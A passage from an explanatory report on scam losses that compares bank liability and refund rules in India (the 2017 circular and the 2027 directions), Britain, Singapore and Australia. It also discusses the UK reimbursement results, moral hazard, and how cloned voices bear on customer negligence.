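Translation software probably matters more to a small team than to a compound, because 15 people can't cover many languages without it. The Thanh Hoa group targeted Japanese and South Korean victims, although none of the foreigners charged came from either country. The group may well have used such software, but some of the Chinese staff may have spoken Japanese or Korean. Le's account of the indictment doesn't mention AI.

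The claim that AI lets a small team do the work of a large one is more speculative. Chatbots can cost less than workers under some assumptions, and the fake dating apps show that chatbots can keep thousands of conversations going. But the network behind those apps was based in China, and nothing suggests that raids had forced it to move. Nobody has compared small teams that use AI with similar teams that don't.

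Investigators could help settle the question by using the computers from the Thanh Hoa hotel to count how many conversations each worker handled, check which messages a model had written and compare the takings with the records from Shunda Park. If 15 people with chatbots could match the takings of 100 without them, breaking up large compounds would do much less to protect victims than one would expect from the number of people removed.

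## Bank liability rules for scam losses

Raids and arrests rarely return a victim's money, and banks hold only part of it. Who bears the remaining loss usually depends on whether the customer agreed to the payment.

Many countries make banks refund unauthorised payments, such as those a criminal makes with a stolen password, unless the customer was careless. In authorised payment fraud, which includes romance-baiting and digital arrest, the bank traditionally owes nothing because it followed the customer's genuine instruction. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), after scammers deceived a woman into sending £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates. It held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear instruction and need not ask whether the payment is wise.

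Two victims of the same gang can therefore get different results. One types a password into a fake bank website, and the gang empties the account. The other believes a fake police officer and transfers money to the gang. Under the traditional rule, only the first has a claim against the bank.

### India's 2017 rules

A Reserve Bank of India circular of July 2017 limits what customers can lose to unauthorised electronic payments. If the bank was at fault, the customer loses nothing. If neither the bank nor the customer was at fault, the customer's liability depends on how soon they report the payment after the bank's alert. Customers who report within three working days lose nothing, and those who take four to seven working days lose at most Rs 5,000 to Rs 25,000, depending on the account. After seven working days, liability is set under the bank's own policy.

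Customers who were negligent, for example by sharing a password, bear all losses until they report them. The bank must prove the negligence, and it bears any losses after the report. TaxGuru (2026), an Indian tax and law site, points out that these rules did not adequately cover payments that victims were tricked into making.

### What changes in January 2027

The Reserve Bank of India published a draft revision in March 2026 and issued the final directions on 24 June. Its *RBI Issues Amendment Directions* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, so the 2017 rules cover any payment made before then.

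The Reserve Bank of India's March draft for *Commercial Banks* (2026) would have closed much of the gap for authorised payments. It defined fraudulent transactions to include payments by a customer "tricked into willingly sending money to a scammer". The final directions omit this category. They cover payments made with credentials that a criminal obtained by fraud, payments a customer approved under coercion or duress, and payments the customer did not authorise. This wording comes from the Reserve Bank of India's directions for *Rural Co-operative Banks* (2026), and Fox Mandal's *RBI Revises Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Transactions* (2026) describes the same categories for commercial banks.

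A digital arrest fits the words "coercion or duress" because the callers threaten the victim with prison. Romance-baiting and fake trading schemes do not, because the victim pays willingly. The omission matters because investment fraud made up 76% of India's reported losses in 2025. ELP's *RBI Tightens Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Electronic Banking Transactions* (2026) calls the customer safeguards substantial, which is fair for stolen credentials but not for investment fraud.

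Lawyers for deceived investors could still argue that the bank is liable. The final directions drop the draft's definition of an authorised transaction and count payments caused by a bank's negligence as unauthorised. A victim could therefore claim that a transfer went through only because the bank had neglected its fraud checks. No court has ruled on this argument, since the directions have not yet taken effect.

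It is also unclear whether digital arrest victims, who pay under threat, are owed a refund when neither they nor the bank was negligent. A negligent bank must reverse the payment and a negligent customer bears the loss, but no paragraph of the directions directly provides for a refund in this situation. The bank has the burden of proving that the customer is liable, so the victim could argue that a bank without such proof must pay. The bank could reply that the directions list the cases in which it must reverse a payment, and that this isn't one of them.

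Banks will have 45 days to decide a domestic complaint and 60 days for a cross-border one, compared with 90 days under the 2017 rules. The draft had proposed 30 days. For credit cards, the bank must provisionally credit the disputed amount within five days. The customer can't spend the credit but pays no interest on the disputed amount while the bank investigates.

### Compensation for small losses

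The same directions create India's first compensation scheme for customers who were negligent. An individual who loses up to Rs 50,000 can receive 85% of the net loss or Rs 25,000, whichever is less. The victim must report the fraud within five days, both to the bank and to the NCRP or the 1930 helpline. Each person can claim once in a lifetime, and the scheme covers only losses in the first year of the new rules.

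The Reserve Bank pays most of the compensation. In a domestic fraud, the victim's bank and the bank that first received the money split the rest equally. In a cross-border fraud, the victim's bank pays all of the rest.

| Loss | Victim receives | Victim bears | Reserve Bank pays | Each bank pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rs 20,000 | Rs 17,000 | Rs 3,000 | Rs 13,000 | Rs 2,000 |
| Rs 40,000 | Rs 25,000 | Rs 15,000 | Rs 19,118 | Rs 2,941 |
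| Rs 50,000 | Rs 25,000 | Rs 25,000 | Rs 19,118 | Rs 2,941 |
| Rs 60,000 | Nothing | Rs 60,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

A victim who loses Rs 50,000 gets half of it back, but one who loses a rupee more gets nothing. The Rs 50,000 limit applies to the gross loss, so a victim who loses Rs 60,000 doesn't qualify even if the bank recovers Rs 30,000 of it.

Read literally, the scheme also favours careless victims over careful ones. It compensates only losses caused by the customer's negligence, so a person who was not negligent but paid Rs 40,000 under threat would have to seek a full refund or get nothing. The Reserve Bank is very unlikely to have intended to leave such a person with nothing.

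In February 2026 a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank of India said that small frauds made up more than two-thirds of cases but only about 15% of the money involved, according to caalley's *RBI to compensate digital fraud victims up to ₹25,000 for first loss* (2026). The scheme could help many people while covering little of the total loss. It will probably help fewer people than these figures suggest, because the Reserve Bank later narrowed the definition to exclude payments that victims made willingly.

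### Pressure from the Supreme Court

India's Supreme Court wants the rules to go further. On 29 October 2026, in its digital arrest case, it ordered that the Reserve Bank's planned measures require financial institutions to repay at least the full loss if their inadequate due diligence led to the fraud. The New Indian Express's *Banks must compensate digital fraud victims for loss if due-diligence failure established* (2026) quotes the Chief Justice as saying that without a penal direction, banks "will never mend their ways." The Court also wants banks to suspend payments that do not fit an account's history.

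A month later it asked the Reserve Bank to consider adding velocity checks, which flag an unusually rapid series of payments, to the proposed liability rules. According to Bar and Bench, the government told the judges that it was considering a single framework, so far only a proposal, under which victims could seek compensation from banks, telecom companies and online platforms.

The Reserve Bank's latest draft concentrates on giving customers more control. MK, in *RBI draft*, describes a one-tap "Stop Switch", payment limits set by customers and an optional check by a trusted person, all from July 2027. A Stop Switch helps someone who notices in time that their password has been stolen, but it does little for someone who still believes the scammer. Approval by a trusted person is more promising against digital arrest, because the callers depend on keeping the victim from talking to anyone.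 But people have to choose the trusted person in advance, and a relative with that role could use it to control an older person's money. Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) argues that such tools must not relieve banks of their duty to prevent fraud and compensate victims.

### Britain, Singapore and Australia

Britain has gone furthest in refunding authorised payments. Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, and the victim does not have to show that either was at fault.

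The UK duty to refund scam victims covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities who send pounds from one UK account to another through Faster Payments or CHAPS, the country's two main systems for bank transfers. Firms must normally pay within five business days. They can deduct an excess of up to £100 and don't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. They can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a specific warning, but not if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist. They can also refuse someone who took part in the fraud.

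Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, covers only phishing in which a scammer imitates a real organisation online and the victim enters login details on a fake website. The scammer then makes a payment without the victim's consent. The framework does not cover payments that victims make themselves, or losses from passwords they give away over the phone.

Singapore's financial and telecom regulators drew up specific duties for each industry. Banks must impose a 12-hour delay on risky transactions after someone activates a new digital security token, send real-time alerts, and let customers report fraud and block their account at any hour. They must also watch for payments that rapidly drain an account. Telecom companies must block text messages from unauthorised senders and filter out known phishing links. A bank that breached any of its duties bears the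 whole loss, even if the telecom company also breached its own. If only the telecom company breached its duties, it pays. If both complied, the victim bears the loss.

Australia's parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025. It requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams. The government designates which industries the framework covers, beginning with banks, telecom companies and digital platforms such as social media. Penalties for serious breaches can exceed A$50 million. Victims have no automatic right to a refund, but they can complain to the company and then to an ombudsman service, or sue for losses caused by a breach. Several companies can share liability if they are all at fault.

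### One loss under four countries' rules

Suppose three adults each lose the equivalent of $10,000 (about Rs 9 lakh) to a scam and report it the same day. The first follows a text message to a fake bank website, and the gang uses the stolen credentials to empty the account. The second, a digital arrest victim, makes a domestic transfer to a mule account. The third, a romance-baiting victim, transfers the money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange, then sends the coins to a fake trading platform.

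| Rules | Stolen credentials | Digital arrest | Romance-baiting through an exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2017 | Refund unless the bank proves negligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| India, from 2027 | Refund unless the bank proves negligence | Refund if the bank was negligent; otherwise unclear | Nothing, unless a court reads "unauthorised" broadly |
| Britain | Refund unless the customer was grossly negligent or dishonest | Refund, less up to £100; the two firms pay half each | Nothing under the mandatory scheme |
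| Singapore | Full refund if the bank or telecom company breached a duty; otherwise nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Australia | Depends on how the customer disclosed the password and whether a company breached a duty | Compensation if a breach of duty caused the loss | Compensation if a breach of duty caused the loss |

The table covers only these schemes, so it leaves out money that an ombudsman or court may still award on other grounds. The Australian entries assume that the framework's duties already apply to the company.

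Only Britain reliably refunds the digital arrest transfer. Its reimbursement scheme does not cover the romance-baiting victim, because the first transfer went to the victim's own account and the second was in cryptocurrency. The scheme would have covered the first transfer if it had gone to an account the scammer controlled at a British exchange. The Financial Ombudsman Service can still order a bank that missed clear warning signs to compensate the victim, though it often reduces the award if the victim was also careless.

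The rules also have gaps for large losses, cash and transfers abroad. A British victim who loses £200,000 in one scam could be £115,000 short after the maximum refund. In India, a negligent customer who loses Rs 9 lakh receives no compensation. The methods that romance-baiting companies prefer fall into these gaps.

### What happened in Britain

In the scheme's first 18 months, to the end of March 2026, firms returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost to scams it covered (PSR, 2026). About £43 million was not returned. Firms closed 82% of claims within five business days and 98% within 35.

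Consumers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 were in scope. The rest, almost a third, would include payments abroad and disputes over goods that a genuine seller failed to deliver, so not all of these claimants were scam victims. The figures exclude anyone who didn't claim because they knew the scheme would not pay.

The regulator's official review, by the consultancy Frontier Economics, found that firms now reimburse 97% of claims in scope. For all claims, including those out of scope, the rate rose from 54% to 65%. The 65% is a better guide to what an ordinary victim can expect, because victims don't choose whether the rules cover their scam. The regulator also compares its 88% with the 61% that the trade body UK Finance reported for 2024. If the UK Finance figure includes payments that the scheme leaves out, the comparison overstates the improvement.

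Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) summarises the finding that scam losses over Faster Payments fell by around 21%, or £73 million a year. There were also nearly 35,000 fewer scams. The firms with the most fraud beforehand improved the most, as one would expect if the cost of refunds made them act.

The review had to separate the scheme's effect from a decline that had already begun. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* puts losses in the first half of 2024 at £145 million, down 18% from a year earlier, before the new rules required any firm to pay refunds. The scheme may have caused part of that fall, because firms knew it was coming. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) found that firms had strengthened their controls since 2023, and that the reimbursement requirement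 was a significant reason but not the only one. In October 2023, the regulator had also begun publishing each large firm's record on scams, which gave firms another reason to improve before refunds began.

The exact £73 million is therefore open to doubt, but the result clearly contradicts the prediction that refunds would lead to more fraud.

### Do refunds make customers careless?

Banks and some economists worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the loss. A customer who expects a refund may ignore a warning or skip a phone call to check. Criminals can also pose as victims, or persuade a friend to send money and claim it back.

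The British results offer little evidence that refunds make customers careless. Firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care, and A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports that the regulator saw no evidence of significant moral hazard. The low rejection rate is weak evidence on its own, because gross negligence is hard to prove and a firm may prefer paying a small claim to investigating it. But the number of scams also fell, and it would probably have risen if refunds had made many people careless.

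Moral hazard should be weaker here than in, say, car insurance. People who drive fast know they are taking a risk, whereas victims of romance-baiting believe they are investing with someone they love, so they don't expect to need a refund and can't be tempted by one. Moral hazard is a stronger concern for ordinary purchases, where a buyer may suspect that a cheap phone from a stranger is a scam and take the chance anyway. Purchase scams made up 73% of British cases in the first half of 2024.

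Firms can choose whether to charge the £100 excess, so researchers could test whether refunds make people careless by comparing small purchase scams at firms that charge it and firms that don't, before and after October 2024. If refunds have this effect, cases should have risen most at the firms that don't charge it, where customers risked nothing.

### How large a share makes a bank act

A bank has more reason to prevent fraud if it pays for some of it. Suppose a bank can run a check that prevents Rs 100 crore of scam losses a year and costs Rs 20 crore, including the trouble it causes honest customers. The check is clearly worthwhile for the public. If the bank bears a share b of the losses, it saves money only when

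b × 100 > 20

or when its share is more than 20%. A bank that pays half, as in Britain, saves Rs 50 crore and should buy the check. A bank that pays 10% saves Rs 10 crore and should not, unless it has another reason, such as its reputation or an order from the regulator.

Under India's small-loss scheme, each bank pays at most 10% of a domestic loss, and the victim's bank pays at most 20% of a cross-border one. For a loss of Rs 50,000, these shares fall to about 6% and 12%, and banks pay nothing on larger losses. The scheme may be good for victims, but it gives banks hardly any incentive to stop large frauds. The Supreme Court's proposal would give them a much stronger incentive, since a bank at fault would owe the full amount.

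Under Singapore's fault-based rules, a bank that has carried out all its listed duties saves nothing by doing more, even if it could easily stop a fraud that the list doesn't mention. Victims also have to find out what the bank did wrong, though the bank holds most of the records. In Britain neither side has to argue about fault, which helps explain why firms settle most claims within a week. But a British bank can do everything reasonable and still owe half of a loss that began with a social media advertisement.

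### Blocked payments and small firms

A bank that must reimburse fraud losses will stop more payments, including some genuine ones. A family may miss the deadline for a house purchase because the bank's software blocked a payment larger than any they had sent before. Since October 2024, British law has let banks delay a payment for up to 72 hours, instead of refusing it, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

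In India, by contrast, Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) reports that the Reserve Bank's November draft dropped an earlier plan for a mandatory one-hour cooling-off period. A general delay would have inconvenienced many honest customers to catch a few frauds, and would not have helped victims whom scammers kept on a video call for days. But an hour would give someone rushed by a relative's cloned voice time to call the relative back. Banks could get much of the benefit by delaying only large first payments to a recipient.

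Liability can also be too much for a small firm. If a British victim loses £85,000, a small payment company that received the money may owe £42,500 for one customer's account. Launderers seem to prefer such companies. Plenitude Consulting found that firms outside Britain's 14 largest banking groups received 41 times as much scam money, relative to the value of their payments, as those groups did. The rules are partly meant to make the cost fall mainly on firms with weak checks, but a new company with good checks could still have losses in one unlucky month that it can't afford.

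The British review found no evidence that firms had left the market. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* adds that the long-term effects on competition and innovation remain uncertain, and that results for consumers still vary between firms. India would need to be more careful if it adopted full liability, because a loss of Rs 1 crore in a single digital arrest scam could exceed the annual profit of a small rural co-operative bank. Insurance or a shared fund could spread that risk, with higher contributions from banks that receive more stolen money.

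### Whether fraud moves to uncovered payments

When domestic transfers become harder, scammers can ask victims to pay by cryptocurrency, by card or to an account abroad instead. The British reduction of £73 million a year is under 6% of the £1.3 billion in total fraud losses that Frontier Economics cites for 2025, so a small shift to other channels could cancel much of it. The consultancy still judged that the scheme's benefits probably outweighed both the firms' costs and any movement to channels outside it.

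That judgement is plausible for cheap purchase scams, whose operators need a payment method that every buyer has. It is less convincing for romance-baiting, because the fake investment is usually in cryptocurrency and scam companies already have a reason to lead victims to an exchange. A refund rule for bank transfers gives them another. Researchers would need to track losses through exchanges and foreign accounts over the same period to see how much moved there.

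Extending refunds to these payments is difficult. A British bank can recover half the cost from another British firm, but not from an exchange in the Seychelles or a digital wallet whose owner it cannot identify. If the sending bank had to cover the whole refund, it might block transfers to all exchanges. Refunding transfers from a bank to a licensed domestic exchange, with the two companies sharing the cost, would be easier because the exchange knows its customer and can see where the coins go next.

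The PSR plans to open a formal consultation on its rules in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

### Platforms and telecom companies

A bank is rarely the first company with a chance to stop a scam, though it may be the first able to see the victim's money move. Before the payment, a social media company may have carried the fake profile, and a telecom company may have delivered the call. In Britain, neither pays any part of the mandatory refund, so neither saves money when scams decline.

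Australia's framework deals most directly with platforms' liability. Under it, a platform that ignored repeated reports about a fake investment advertisement could owe compensation along with the bank. But if a victim saw the advertisement on one platform, chatted on another and paid through two banks, an ombudsman has the difficult task of deciding how much of the loss each failure caused. Each company will probably blame the others, and the victim may wait a long time for a decision that would take five days under Britain's rules.

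The EU chose a middle course in a deal on new payment rules that its negotiators reached in November 2025. Under the deal, banks refund certain victims first, and a platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it may then have to repay the bank. The victim doesn't have to prove what the platform knew. The bank has a reason to prove it, since it can recover the refund, and it has lawyers and data from many victims.

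India's 2026 directions mention telecom companies but do not make them pay. If a telecom company issues a duplicate SIM card to a criminal, who then receives the victim's one-time passwords, the directions call this a "third-party breach". The bank must reverse the payment in full if the customer reports it within five days. The directions don't give the bank a way to recover that money from the telecom company, which is outside the Reserve Bank's authority. The single compensation framework that the government is considering could fix this.

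### Cloned voices and customer negligence

A convincing imitation makes it harder to call a victim careless. In the experiments by Barrington and colleagues, listeners recognised only 61% of cloned voices as artificial, so most people could not meet a standard that required them to hear the difference. A bank could still reasonably ask whether the customer tried to call the real person back.

The effect of AI imitation on reimbursement depends on how the negligence test is worded. In Britain, the payment firm has to show that the victim was grossly negligent, meaning very seriously careless, and must consider the circumstances of the scam. A victim who heard a perfect copy of a daughter's voice would have a strong case without any special rule on AI. Firms there reject only 3% of claims for lack of care, so better imitations are unlikely to change many results.

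The Reserve Bank of India's list of negligent acts includes giving credentials to another person "whether intentionally or otherwise", regardless of how convincing that person was. On a strict reading, someone who reads out a one-time password to a cloned voice is as negligent as someone who posts it online. The draft directions treated any disclosure as negligence, but the final version gives it as an example of failing to take reasonable care. A customer can therefore argue that disclosure was reasonable in the circumstances, although the example still favours the bank.

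Indian judges have not always accepted that a deceived customer was negligent. In *State Bank of India v Pallabh Bhowmick* (January 2025), the Supreme Court left in place a ruling that the bank had to refund about Rs 94,000. A caller posing as a retailer's customer service agent had persuaded the customer to install an app, and the bank claimed that he had shared his passwords. The Court noted that banks have technology to detect fraud and that he had reported the loss within a day. It also told customers to stay vigilant and never share one-time passwords. The scam did not involve AI, but the same reasoning would help a victim deceived by a cloned voice.

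Neither the Reserve Bank's directions nor its list of negligent acts mentions cloned voices or deepfakes. An explicit exception for AI would be a mistake because few victims could prove that software had produced the voice, and a victim deceived by a skilled human mimic deserves the same treatment. Guidance for banks could instead focus on what the customer knew at the time, whether the caller stopped the customer from checking, and how specific the bank's warning was.

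The directions count it as negligence to ignore a "specific, directed and clear" warning that a payment is probably a scam. That standard is sensible for someone who has time to think, but digital arrest callers can tell a frightened victim how to answer the bank's questions, and a chatbot can prepare a romance-baiting victim for the exact wording of the warning. When a bank sees an older customer dismiss a warning and send most of their savings to a new account, it knows the warning failed and can still call the customer or hold the payment. Ending the bank's liability once the customer has clicked through would remove its incentive to do so.
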